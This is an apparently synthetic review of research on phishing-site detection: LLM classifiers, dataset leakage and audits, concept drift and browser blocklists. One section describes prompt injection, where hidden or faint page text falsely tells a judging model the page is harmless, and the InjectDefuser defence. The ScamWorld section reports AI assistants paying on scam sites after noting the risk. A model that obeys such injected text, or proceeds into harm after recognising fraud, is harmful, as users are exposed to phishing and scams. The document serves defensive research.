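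One test page copied Amazon's sign-in page but was on a college's domain. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, identified the brand as Amazon and the domain as unrelated to the company, and gave the page a score of 9.

### One prompt, one verdict

Koide and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 phishing sites from March and April 2023 and 1,000 legitimate ones.

| Model | What it received | Recall | Precision |
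|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Address, code, screenshot | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4 | Address, code, text from the screenshot | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Address, code, text from the screenshot | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Address, code, text from the screenshot | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | Address only | 75.5% | 98.4% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4V detected all 172 phishing sites that didn't closely resemble the real company's site, a kind that detectors based on comparing screenshots find hard to catch. But half the test sites were phishing. If only 1% were, GPT-4V's precision would be about 44%, because it wrongly flagged 13 of 1,000 legitimate sites. The legitimate sites were also easy to classify, because they belonged to brands that phishers imitate or were among the 2,000 most popular domains, and a language model can probably recognize most of them.

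Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, used a much larger set of 19,131 phishing pages from January to September 2024. They kept at most three pages from each group of look-alikes, so the designs vary widely. They used only 243 legitimate pages, one per brand. The models could also answer "uncertain", which greatly affected the results.

| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Phishing pages "uncertain" | Legitimate pages flagged | Legitimate pages "uncertain" |
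|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama (open model) | 70.1% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen (open model) | 65.2% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| Phishpedia, longer brand list | 43.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 would catch 94% of the phishing pages and flag 3% of the legitimate ones if a browser let every "uncertain" page through. Blocking those pages instead would raise the figures to 99% and 25%. A paper that reports only one of these pairs can make the same model look either cautious or too prone to false alarms to use.

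Llama also refused to answer for 196 phishing pages, most of which imitated social media sites. Ji and Kim had Gemini summarize the models' explanations. According to that summary, all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's false alarms involved pages that asked for personal data.

Giving models more information didn't always improve their answers. When Ji and Kim asked models only which brand a phishing page imitated, Gemini was right 94% of the time from the screenshot, 72% from the page code and 30% from the address. Adding the address to the screenshot made almost no difference to Gemini's score but cut Llama's from 89% to 63%. Llama, the weaker model, seems to have given too much weight to misleading text in the address.

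### Dividing the work

Other systems give a language model narrower tasks, much as PhishIntention divides its work between several networks. PhishLLM (2024) uses a model to name the brand and judge whether the page asks for credentials, without a fixed list of brands and domains. The system in *KnowPhish* (2024) uses a model for similar tasks but adds a large knowledge base of brands. *PhishAgent* (2024) combines a stored knowledge base with online searches, and a language model makes the final decision. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) notes that PhishAgent's performance drops sharply without the searches.

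*PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) had four copies of a model debate whether each page was phishing. One examined the address, one the page code, one the visible text and one the brand. If a moderator found that they disagreed, each copy was given the others' arguments and answered again. At the end, a judge gave the verdict. The system did not use screenshots.

On 500 phishing and 500 legitimate pages, the debate using GPT-4o caught 98.2% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caught 99.2% but had a false positive rate of 14.4%, partly because Li and colleagues counted eight "uncertain" answers as errors. If 1% of pages were phishing, only 16% of the pages flagged by even the GPT-4o version would be phishing.

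To find out whether the debate itself helped, they compared three methods using the smaller GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 97.4% | 63.4% | 4.7 |
| One model reasoning step by step | 93.4% | 12.0% | 10.5 |
| Debate | 98.0% | 10.2% | 37.5 |

Most of the drop in false alarms came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. The debate's further advantage comes partly from counting "uncertain" answers as errors. The step-by-step method made 60 errors on legitimate pages, but 34 of them were "uncertain" answers. It called only 26 legitimate pages phishing, while the debate called 51 phishing. But the debate missed fewer phishing pages, 10 compared with 17, excluding "uncertain" answers.

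In the paper's worked example, the page showed only a hosting company's error message, but its address contained part of a bank's name. Two of the four models first classified it as legitimate, then switched to phishing after receiving the others' arguments. The final verdict matched the label, but the same reasoning could lead the models to flag a harmless broken page with an odd address.

Step-by-step prompting has helped less in other tests. In *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection* (2026), breaking the question into smaller ones raised F1 scores by an average of 0.03 for models that judged only the URL.

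*MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a model that decides its own next steps. It can read the page text, examine the screenshot or a single image, search the web, and follow links. The image tools use Claude 3 Sonnet. The agent also stores its past investigations. If it finds enough similar cases among them, it adopts their majority verdict instead of investigating the new page.

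Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,765 suspicious addresses from five social media platforms, 516 of which led to phishing. They report a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 92.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.7%. PhishLLM had a recall of 72.0% and a precision of 35.4%. A single prompt without tools or memory had a recall of 71.1% and a precision of 97.0%.

These comparisons need some caution because the detectors don't seem to have judged the same mix of pages. With recall *R*, precision *P* and accuracy *A*, the share of phishing pages in a test is

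share = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1/*P* − 1)]

The formula's denominator is the number of errors per phishing page, counting both misses and false alarms. The formula gives 22% for the full agent, fairly close to the actual 19%, and 49% for the single prompt. Precision and accuracy therefore can't be compared directly, and the difference in recall may partly reflect different pages.

The agent raised false alarms more often on older collections. On TR-OP, which contains 5,000 phishing pages from 2023 and 5,000 legitimate ones, its recall was 98.6%, but its precision of 88.7% implies that it flagged about one legitimate page in eight. URLTran, a much smaller language model trained to judge addresses alone, was more accurate on this set (98.1%, against 93.0% for the agent). Because a program can sort TR-OP so well by address, the set is a poor test of whether a detector can interpret page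 content. On the social media addresses, many of which used link shorteners or well-known hosting sites, URLTran's recall fell to 80.4%.

A wrong verdict stored in the memory can influence later ones. When Chen and colleagues reversed half of the stored verdicts, recall fell from 91% to 75%.

### Newer models and unfamiliar sites

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested models on legitimate sites that the models were less likely to know. They picked 250 at random from the bottom tenth of a list of the million most popular domains. With a prompt that only asked whether the site was phishing, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.6% of them, Llama 4 Maverick 2.0%, Grok 4 Fast 5.2% and Gemma 3 27B 6.5%. More detailed instructions, based on ChatPhishDetector's, lowered the rate for GPT-5 and Llama but raised it for Grok and Gemma.

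GPT-5's 1.6% false-positive rate is based on only four wrongly flagged sites, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%. Even at 1.6%, if one page in 1,000 were phishing and GPT-5 caught all of them, about 94% of its alarms would be false. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same problem in Dalton and colleagues' tests when phishing pages were rare.

The most recent results concern scam sites more broadly, including fake shops and investment schemes. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate sites, so that models could click through them safely. In one experiment, they asked each model whether the site was a scam. In the other, they gave the model a task to do for a user, such as buying a product or booking a rental, without mentioning scams.

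| Model | Scam sites recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams | Scam sites where the assistant paid, shared details or took another harmful final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 0% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 8% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 6% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash | 99–100% | 2–9% | 18–26% |

The recognition rates are impressive because a brand-comparison detector cannot detect most of these sites. But the test made the fraud visible, whereas real fake shops often look normal until the goods fail to arrive. The researchers made sure that every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and they had to add that sign themselves on about half the sites. The test also included only 53 legitimate sites, so a model that raised no false alarms could still wrongly flag more than 5% of legitimate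 sites in general.

A model that can recognise a scam may still fall for it while carrying out a task for a user. When asked directly, the models identified as scams 95% of the sites that had deceived them when they were acting as assistants. In 45% of the cases where an assistant took the harmful step, it had already noted a specific risk, such as a deposit to a private individual. It often treated the user's request as permission to continue. The assistants went ahead much less often with passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets (2%) than with payments (28%).

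Adding a one-sentence warning to the request that some sites might be scams reduced the share of harmful final steps by 24 percentage points across three of the models, and the share of tasks they completed on legitimate sites by three points. The two experiments gave the models different instructions, so they can't establish whether an assistant that paid had recognised the fraud.

### Text that the model reads and people do not

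A phisher can include text addressed to the language model that judges the page, and the model may obey that text or accept its claims. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because the operator's instructions and the page's contents both reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to keep them apart. The added text need not make the page less convincing to victims, because the model may read code that the page doesn't display, or text so faint or tiny that people overlook it.

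Koide and colleagues made imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and inserted each of 25 messages in each of eight places, which gave 2,000 test pages. Before the insertions, the models had correctly flagged all ten pages in five trials each. The pages had random, meaningless domain names, which should have made them easy to recognise as fake.

An attack counted as successful whenever the model did not return a valid verdict of "phishing", whether it answered "legitimate", refused, or used the wrong format. An automated system can't base a warning on an unusable answer, so the phisher may benefit even if the model's explanation mentions signs of phishing. How much the phisher gains depends on how the system handles failed checks. If it sends them all to a human reviewer, a refusal causes a delay and extra work, but the page doesn't automatically pass.

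With the plain prompt, the attacks succeeded on 39.9% of pages for GPT-5 and 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. False claims that the page had a harmless purpose worked best, succeeding 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Text in code that browsers don't display was generally more effective than text in the visible page. A model that reads images well can be more vulnerable to faint text because it is more likely to read it.

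Injected text in the address alone had less effect but still defeated GPT-5 with the plain prompt in 20% of 200 tests. Injected text also disrupted narrower tasks. In a small test with 40 altered pages, it disrupted GPT-5's judgement of whether a page asked for credentials in 20% of cases and its identification of the brand in 12.5%. Systems such as PhishLLM and KnowPhish depend on these steps, so an error in either can make the final verdict wrong.

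### Defences against injected text

Koide and colleagues' defence, InjectDefuser, has three parts. First, it puts the page's contents between markers that a phisher can't predict, and tells the model to treat everything inside them as evidence and never as instructions. It also splits the address into its parts so that the model can find the actual domain more easily. Second, it looks up the brand's genuine domains and gives them to the model. This step again requires a reference list that someone must keep current. Third, it checks that the model's answer has the required format, repairs small mistakes, and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

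The researchers also altered 25 real phishing pages in nine ways each. The table compares the results with and without the defence.

| Model | 2,000 test pages: plain prompt | Detailed prompt | With defence | 225 altered real pages: plain prompt | With defence | Legitimate sites flagged with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
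| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 25.2% |

*All columns except the last give the share of attacks that succeeded.*

The defence worked far better for GPT-5 than for the other models. With Gemma, it made the detector flag a quarter of the little-visited legitimate sites, up from 6.5%, so some of its protection came from flagging more sites overall. GPT-5's rate was 8.9% on real pages, about 30 times the 0.3% on artificial ones, which suggests that the lower figure is too optimistic for practical use. The attacks were also simple, single attempts. A phisher who could test messages against the defence and revise them might do better.

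Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear case of text aimed at a language-model detector. They did not test whether visitors would notice the altered pages.

Using several sources of evidence may also help. Chen and colleagues edited screenshots of phishing pages on social media platforms' own domains, adding text that falsely presented the pages as official. Recall fell from 80% to 52% for a system that identifies the brand from the screenshot and then compares it with the address, but only from 90% to 88% for their agent. However, they altered only the screenshots and left intact the text that the agent collected separately, which a phisher also controls.

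### Cost and delay

GPT-5 with InjectDefuser took an average of 14.65 seconds per site, including about three seconds for the defence's own processing. InjectDefuser's longer instructions added less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each check.

Prices have fallen enough that delay is now often a bigger obstacle than cost. In 2023, GPT-4V took 25 seconds and cost about 18 cents per site, while GPT-3.5 took 14 seconds and cost less than one cent. In Ji and Kim's later test, GPT-4.1 took about five seconds and Gemini 2.0 Flash about three. The debate with GPT-4o mini took 37.5 seconds but cost only about a third of a cent.

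All of these systems are too slow for a browser that has to respond within a few hundred milliseconds. Much smaller language models come closer to that speed. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports a median time of 0.39 seconds for PhishLang, which analyzes addresses and page code and is small enough to run on a user's device.

Chen and colleagues' agent works outside the browser. In production, it processes about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week, and other security services verify the ones it flags. At the 4.46 seconds per address measured in the laboratory, a single machine could process a week's addresses in about 74 hours.

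## Re-examinations of the datasets and published studies

If the phishing and legitimate pages in a dataset differ in a way unrelated to fraud, a classifier can learn that difference and score well on tests but be of little practical use. Several research groups have re-examined published datasets and studies for such problems.

### How a dataset can flatter a classifier

Phishing pages are often short-lived, so a program that visits a reported address too late saves whatever has replaced the page, such as a "404 Not Found" message. The dataset still labels it "phishing". Dalton and colleagues list other reasons a program may save the wrong page. The site may demand a CAPTCHA, block visitors from certain countries, or redirect the program to the real company's site, so that a genuine bank page ends up among the phishing examples.

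Collections of phishing pages often include error pages and empty pages, even when researchers work quickly. *PhishSim* (2022) checked PhishTank every three hours and collected about 13,300 phishing pages, but kept only 9,034 after removing error pages and empty ones. If these pages stay in the dataset, a classifier can learn to treat error messages as a sign of phishing.

Many researchers took their legitimate examples from lists of popular sites, which usually contain only domain names, while phishing feeds give complete addresses. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) gives the example of a list that includes `www.netflix.com` but not `www.netflix.com/au/login`. A classifier trained on such data can do well just by checking whether anything follows the domain.

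In PhreshPhish, where most legitimate addresses come from people's actual browsing, the pattern is reversed, and legitimate addresses tend to have longer paths than phishing addresses. The median legitimate address has 29 characters after the domain, while the median phishing address has only a slash. A classifier that had learned to treat long paths as a sign of phishing would mostly flag legitimate pages.

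Duplicates are another weakness. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) rejected one public dataset of web addresses because 47.6% of its rows were exact duplicates. Near-copies are harder to find. Two phishers who use the same phishing kit produce almost identical pages at unrelated addresses, so removing duplicate addresses doesn't prevent leakage between training and test data.

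A random split also ignores date order. If a collection covers January to December, the classifier trains on some December pages and is tested on some January ones, so it may have learned from campaigns that began months after a test page appeared. *Machine learning approaches for phishing detection and cybersecurity awareness in digital infrastructure* reports a test with explicit controls against leakage but no separation by date, and describes its results as an upper bound on what a deployed system would achieve.

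### A worked example of leakage

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 phishing pages. Of these, 700 come from 70 phishing kits, with ten near-identical pages per kit, and the other 300 each have their own design. The researchers randomly assign 70% of the pages to the training set.

For a kit page in the test set, the chance that none of its nine siblings is in the training set is about 0.3⁹, or one in 50,000. Almost every kit page in the test therefore has a near-copy that the classifier has already seen. If the classifier recognises all of these copies but only 60% of designs that are new to it, the result is as follows:

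| Phishing pages in the test set | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of training pages | 210 | 210 |
| New designs | 90 | 54 |
| Total | 300 | 264 |

The measured recall is 88%, although the classifier catches only 60% of new designs. In general, if a share *s* of the test pages have copies in the training set and the classifier recognises all of them, then

measured recall = *s* + (1 − *s*) × recall on new designs

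The 88% has some value because phishers reuse kits, and a detector that catches the next copy of a known kit is useful. Abbasi and colleagues built AZProtect around this kind of reuse. But the figure applies only if future pages include the same share of copies, and it is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a new kit.

Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping all pages from one kit on the same side of the split, but they usually don't know which kit produced a page. Dalton and colleagues therefore look for near-copies by comparing the pages' word weights. To avoid comparing every pair, they use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts pages into bins so that similar pages usually share a bin. This filter works on page code, so it could miss two pages that look the same to a visitor but have very different code.

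### The PhreshPhish audit

Dalton and colleagues collected the PhreshPhish dataset from July 2024 to December 2025. The phishing addresses came mainly from PhishTank, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and the security company Netcraft. Most of the legitimate addresses came from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot, a security product. A program opened each phishing address in a real browser within minutes of the report, and varied its network address and browser identity because phishers often hide their pages from automated visitors.

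The researchers then cleaned the data. A program first removed duplicate addresses, pages without code, and pages with words such as "404", "forbidden" or "error" in their titles. It then grouped similar pages and showed a person one page from each group, starting with the largest. If the person rejected that page, the program also deleted its close neighbours. This let one person clean thousands of pages in about an hour.

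To judge the quality of other datasets, they applied the same procedure to two prominent collections, one from Aljofey and colleagues and one called Crawling2024. Each took about an hour of manual work.

| | Aljofey and colleagues | Crawling2024 | PhreshPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages at the start | 27,280 | 26,687 | 250,002 |
| Removed automatically | 14,558 | 7,749 | 0 |
| Removed after manual inspection | 3,324 | 3,945 | 2,418 |
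| Share of phishing pages removed | 65.5% | 43.8% | 0.97% |
| Share of legitimate pages removed | 35.6% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

The totals for the two older datasets seem to exclude duplicate addresses, so the share of unusable entries may be even higher. The first of these datasets had 2,936 duplicates among its phishing pages.

Dalton and colleagues were promoting a rival dataset, PhreshPhish, and the comparison favours it. They had already cleaned it with the same procedure, so the automatic stage was bound to find nothing more. The manual stage alone gives a fairer comparison. It removed 26% of the remaining phishing pages from the first dataset, 21% from Crawling2024 and 1% from PhreshPhish. This still isn't quite equal, because PhreshPhish had already been cleaned manually and is so large that an hour of inspection probably covered a smaller part of it.

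The filter can also remove valid examples, such as a scam page that shows a fake virus warning and has "error" in its title. Still, most of the pages removed from Aljofey and colleagues' dataset had titles that matched the filter, mainly error messages like "404 Not Found". Anyone with a copy of the data can check this, so the conclusion that the dataset contains thousands of dead pages doesn't depend much on trusting the auditors.

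Their estimate of how many pages would survive a complete cleaning is weaker. Based on the rejection rates so far, they suggest that only about 3,200 of the 27,280 phishing pages would remain. But they inspected the largest groups first, and identical error messages tend to form large groups, so more of the uninspected pages may survive than the estimate assumes.

The audit also didn't measure how much the bad pages had inflated published results, which would require retraining the published classifiers on the cleaned data. The counts do show that an easy shortcut, unrelated to phishing itself, was available. In Crawling2024, 24% of the phishing pages and 2% of the legitimate ones had titles that the filter rejected. A program that labelled every such page as phishing would be right about nine times in ten on that dataset.

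Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that the phishing pages their program managed to save for PhreshPhish may be less sophisticated than those it missed, and may also be easier to detect.

### Das and colleagues' review

Das, Baki and colleagues (*SOK*, 2019) reviewed research on phishing addresses, websites and emails, mostly from 2010 to 2017. They assessed how well it handled four difficulties that set security apart from most uses of machine learning: attackers adapt, attacks are rare, detectors must respond quickly, and good data is scarce.

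Das and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on phishing URLs and found that most reported results only for datasets with similar numbers of phishing and legitimate examples. Only about 23% of the papers used datasets of 100,000 URLs or more. Many of the papers that took legitimate examples from Alexa's list of popular domains, which doesn't include URL paths, didn't mention any step to deal with the missing paths. Few papers tested whether a detector still worked on data from another source.

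### PHILTER's assessment of 55 detectors

*SoK: PHILTER*, which Alam, Rahman and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, is a more formal assessment. They started with 457 search results and narrowed them by date, topic, and the standing of the journal or conference. Papers on feature classifiers also needed a minimum number of citations, with some exceptions. After adding papers from reference lists, they had 55 papers, of which 35 described feature classifiers.

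They rated each paper High, Medium or Low on four functional criteria and three security criteria.

| Criterion | What a paper needed for a High rating | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing tactics | Separate results for each tactic, such as hacked sites or look-alike addresses | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Legitimate pages | Tests on little-known sites and on pages that show other companies' logos | 5% | 20% | 75% |
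| Explanations | A reason for each verdict | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Reporting | Error measures for each class and an overall measure that suits rare phishing | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| Concept drift | A design that copes with change and a test on later pages | 16% | 35% | 49% |
| Active attacks | Tests against a varied set of altered pages | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| Privacy | Sensitive data stays on the user's device or has strong protection | 33% | 0% | 67% |

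*The first four criteria are functional, and the last three concern security.*

No paper was rated High on all seven criteria. None was rated High on the first, because none reported separate results for each tactic. Dropping that criterion wouldn't change the conclusion, since the best paper was rated High on only four.

Two language models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each paper, quoted evidence and proposed ratings. They disagreed on 117 of the 385 ratings, and a second copy of o4-mini settled those cases. Two experts then checked every rating against the paper and changed 40, agreeing with the other 89.6%. This figure may overstate the models' reliability because the experts saw the proposed ratings and quoted evidence before deciding. Agreement was lowest for concept drift, at 82%.

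#### What the ratings can show

Alam and colleagues rated papers without running any of the detectors. A High rating for legitimate pages means that the researchers tested the right kinds of page, whatever the result. Phishpedia got this rating, yet it wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate snapshots in Ji and colleagues' comparison of visual detectors. A Low rating may only mean that the researchers left out a test. Alam and colleagues also accepted a written explanation of how a detector could meet a requirement by working with another tool, even if nobody had combined the two.

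They suggest that meeting more of the criteria tends to lower accuracy, because the papers that reported accuracies of 80% to 90% did comparatively well on drift and active attacks. But there were only three such papers, and their lower accuracy may reflect harder tests, in which case their detectors could be as good as those that scored 99% on easy tests.

PHILTER covers some things that Das and colleagues did not rate paper by paper, including privacy and explanations. But it is more lenient about test sets that overstate how common phishing is. A paper can get a High rating for reporting even if half its test pages are phishing, as long as it includes the right measures. Das and colleagues looked at the proportion of phishing pages, which matters more for precision, as Dalton and colleagues' tests at different base rates showed.

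Reporting seems to have improved, since five of the six papers from 2025 were rated High on it. The choice of legitimate pages has not improved, and five of the same six papers were rated Low on it.

### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the pages a classifier meets, which makes what it learned less valid. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, define it as a change in *P*(*x*, *y*), the joint probability of a page's features *x* and its label *y*. This probability has two parts:

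*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

The first part is how common the features are, and the second is how likely a page with those features is to be phishing. They can change separately or together.

The share of pages that use encrypted connections can change over time, and so can the share of those pages that are phishing. As an invented example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate pages, and that 5% of the phishing pages and 50% of the legitimate ones are encrypted. Then 27.5% of all pages are encrypted, and about 9% of those are phishing. If the shares later rise to 90% and 95%, then 92.5% of all pages are encrypted, and nearly half of those are phishing. A classifier that learned to treat encryption as a sign of legitimacy in the first period would do badly in the second.

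### Training on older pages and testing on newer ones

Ejaz, Mian and Manzoor (2023), in *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning*, collected about 180,000 phishing and legitimate pages from 2018 to 2020 and divided them into six chronological sets. They trained a neural network on the page code and compared three ways of handling newer pages.

| Method | Loss of performance over time |
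|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | More than 20.65% |
| Transfer learning | 8% |
| Continual learning | 2.45% |

Transfer learning retrains the last few layers of the network on new pages. The network adapts to these but can lose some of its ability to recognise old ones. Continual learning tries to prevent this. One of the methods that Ejaz and colleagues used, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

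loss = error on new pages + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for the older pages. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can change unimportant weights freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty. This helps if old phishing designs come back, and it avoids having to store and retrain on every page ever collected.

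The labels probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. A page counted as phishing if more than ten antivirus products flagged it, and as legitimate if three or fewer did. Pages flagged by four to ten products, which are probably the hard cases, were in neither group.

A newer detector's performance fell less over a longer period. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports a drop of about 10% when a detector trained on pages nearly five years old was tested on 3,000 phishing and 3,000 legitimate sites from January 2026. But the legitimate sites came from a ranking of popular domains, so the test may have missed false alarms on obscure sites.

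Fernando and Komninos studied web addresses without the content of the pages. They took about 10,000 addresses from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024, and trained a random forest on one year at a time. Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Training year | Tested on the same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
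| 2016 | 86.3% / 10.8% | 56.2% / 21.4% | 65.9% / 33.4% | 56.9% / 19.3% |
| 2019 | 83.1% / 14.2% | – | 75.9% / 21.5% | 68.1% / 19.7% |
| 2021 | 78.4% / 16.9% | – | – | 68.9% / 19.7% |

The classifier trained on 2016 data caught 86% of phishing addresses from that year but only 57% of those from 2024, with almost twice as many false alarms. Training on 2021 data instead raised recall on the 2024 addresses by 12 percentage points. Data from 2019 gave most of that gain, so recall did not improve steadily with each newer year of training data.

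Time may not be the only cause of these losses, because each year's addresses came from a different dataset. The 2016 classifier caught fewer phishing addresses from 2019 than from 2021, which would be odd if only age mattered. Some of the paper's figures for another classifier, a Bayesian network, are also identical across experiments, which suggests copying mistakes.

Fernando and Komninos also tried to correct for drift without retraining the classifier. Their program measures how far each address is from known phishing and legitimate ones, and reverses the classifier's prediction if the address is much closer to the other class. With this correction, the 2016 classifier detected 74.1% of the 2024 phishing addresses, and its false positive rate fell to 10.3%. The program sets its thresholds with a separate calibration set, so it had more data than the classifier alone.

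*BadDomains* reports a larger drop for a detector that examines newly registered domains. Its F1 score was 0.79 on registrations from September 2023 to March 2024, but 0.17 during a trial deployment that began in November 2024. The researchers attribute the drop to drift and note that the share of phishing domains had fallen from 0.85% to 0.15%.

The lower base rate explains part of the drop in F1. If precision and recall were both 0.79 at first, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.53. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as changes in how phishers register domains.

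### Differences between datasets

Two datasets can differ as much as data from two different periods. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) found in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* that the features used to detect phishing URLs often depend on the dataset. Path length also depends on the dataset, indicating phishing in some collections and legitimate pages in PhreshPhish.

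In *The Challenge of URL-based Phishing Detection Using In-The-Wild Data*, Cohen, Chew and colleagues rebuilt published URL classifiers and tested them on URLs collected in the wild. They concluded that the validity of many of these models was in doubt.

### Changing web technology and deliberate adaptation

Web pages change for reasons unrelated to detectors. Site builders adopt new frameworks, browsers begin to require encryption, and phishers who copy a bank's new login page also copy its new code. Phishers may also change a page because detectors now catch it. Both kinds of change can lower a classifier's accuracy, and Ejaz and colleagues attribute the losses they measured to both.

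Legitimate pages can help separate attackers' evasion from ordinary changes in the web, because their owners have little reason to hide from phishing detectors. Ejaz and colleagues plotted the features of legitimate and phishing pages separately and report shifts over the three years, so at least some of the drift probably came from the web itself. Their plots can't show how much, and changes in which pages people submitted to the two reporting sites could also have contributed.

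How long retraining helps depends on why the classifier became less accurate. If web technology changed, a classifier retrained on new pages should work until the next such change, which may be years away. If phishers are adapting to the detector, they can adapt to the retrained version too, so it may need updating far more often. Google's system retrains every day, which suits either case.

A more direct test of whether phishers deliberately adapt to detectors would compare changes in the features a widely used detector relies on with changes in similar features it ignores. If phishing pages changed mainly in the features the detector uses, and did so soon after it was updated, deliberate adaptation would be the more likely explanation. None of these time-ordered studies made that comparison.

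## Measurements of detectors in use in browsers and blocklists

Whittaker and colleagues published what is still the fullest account of a working phishing detector. They described the classifier behind Google's blocklist, which Firefox, Chrome and Safari all used, as it ran in 2009. Most later evidence comes from outside researchers, who put up harmless phishing pages to see when browsers began to block them, or monitored victims' visits to real ones.

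### Google's classifier in 2009

Each day the system received about five million web addresses from spam that Gmail had caught and about a thousand reports from users. For privacy, it accepted an address from spam only if several Gmail users had received it. It first dropped malformed addresses and any page on a hand-made list of 2,778 popular, safe sites. Besides features that outsiders can measure, its logistic regression used PageRank (Google's measure of a page's standing on the web) and a reputation score based on how much of a domain's email was not spam.

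PageRank also determined which pages were popular enough to need a manual check before blocking. People reviewed less than 1% of incoming pages. A final step merged similar addresses into broader patterns, which could also block pages the classifier had missed from the same attack.

Google retrained the classifier every day on about ten million pages from the previous three months. The engineers tested each new version on pages it had not learned from, and released it only if its precision and recall both exceeded 90%. They divided the pages by date into blocks of almost three weeks. Phishing attacks rarely lasted more than a few days, so most fell within one block, and near-copies of training pages seldom appeared in the test data.

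The learning method seems to have mattered little here too. A random forest with 3,000 preselected features did about as well as Google's software, which selected its features from more than a million.

In the first half of 2009, the system automatically listed 165,382 phishing pages. PhishTank's volunteers confirmed 47,203 in the same period.

### The test on pages from August 2009

Whittaker and colleagues trained a classifier on pages from mid-April to mid-July 2009 and tested it on about 1.5 million pages from the first two weeks of August. Phishing pages made up 1.1% of the test set.

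| | Classifier flags the page | Classifier passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Google's blocklist | 15,585 | 1,382 | 16,967 |
| Not on the blocklist | 166 | 1,498,943 | 1,499,109 |

The classifier's recall was 91.85% and its precision was 98.95%. It wrongly flagged about one legitimate page in 9,000, and the test was large enough to measure a rate that low.

Google's system was also fast, scoring half the pages in the April to July traffic within 76 seconds of receiving them, although a few took hours because Google limited how quickly it opened pages on any one site. PhishTank's median time to verify a report was more than ten hours in March 2009 and more than fifty in June. The 76 seconds exclude the time before Google learned of a page from a spam message or user report, and the time browsers took to fetch the updated list.

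The labels are the weakest part of the test. The test counted a page as phishing only if it was on Google's blocklist by August 24, so when the classifier and the blocklist both missed a phishing page, the miss counted as a correct decision. If the test set contained another 17,000 phishing pages that both had missed, the true recall would be 46%.

The labels weren't independent of the classifier, either. Earlier versions of it had put most of the pages on the blocklist, so the test partly measured whether two versions of the same program agreed. If both versions wrongly flagged a small shop's site, the test counted the error as a correct detection unless someone complained. Google checked complaints and user reports by hand to keep mistakes from feeding back into training. Whittaker and colleagues took the small number of complaints as a sign that the list was accurate, but the owner of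 an obscure site might never notice the warning.

Small improvements in the labels changed the measured recall and precision. In cross-validation on the spring and summer pages, recall was 95.0% and precision 97.5%. In the August test, for which Google had ten more days to correct the labels, recall was lower and precision higher. Most of the corrections identified phishing pages that had been labeled legitimate. Before the corrections, the ones the classifier flagged had counted as false positives, and the ones it missed had counted as true negatives.

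The error rates were also measured on pages that were already suspicious, since they came from spam or user reports. If the classifier had the same error rates on every page people open, and one in 20,000 of those were phishing, its precision would be only 29% by Bayes' rule. The real figure could be higher, because pages advertised in spam probably resemble phishing more than ordinary pages do, or lower, because people visit many local banks and small shops that rarely appear in spam. Google avoided the problem by classifying only suspicious pages and giving browsers the resulting list.

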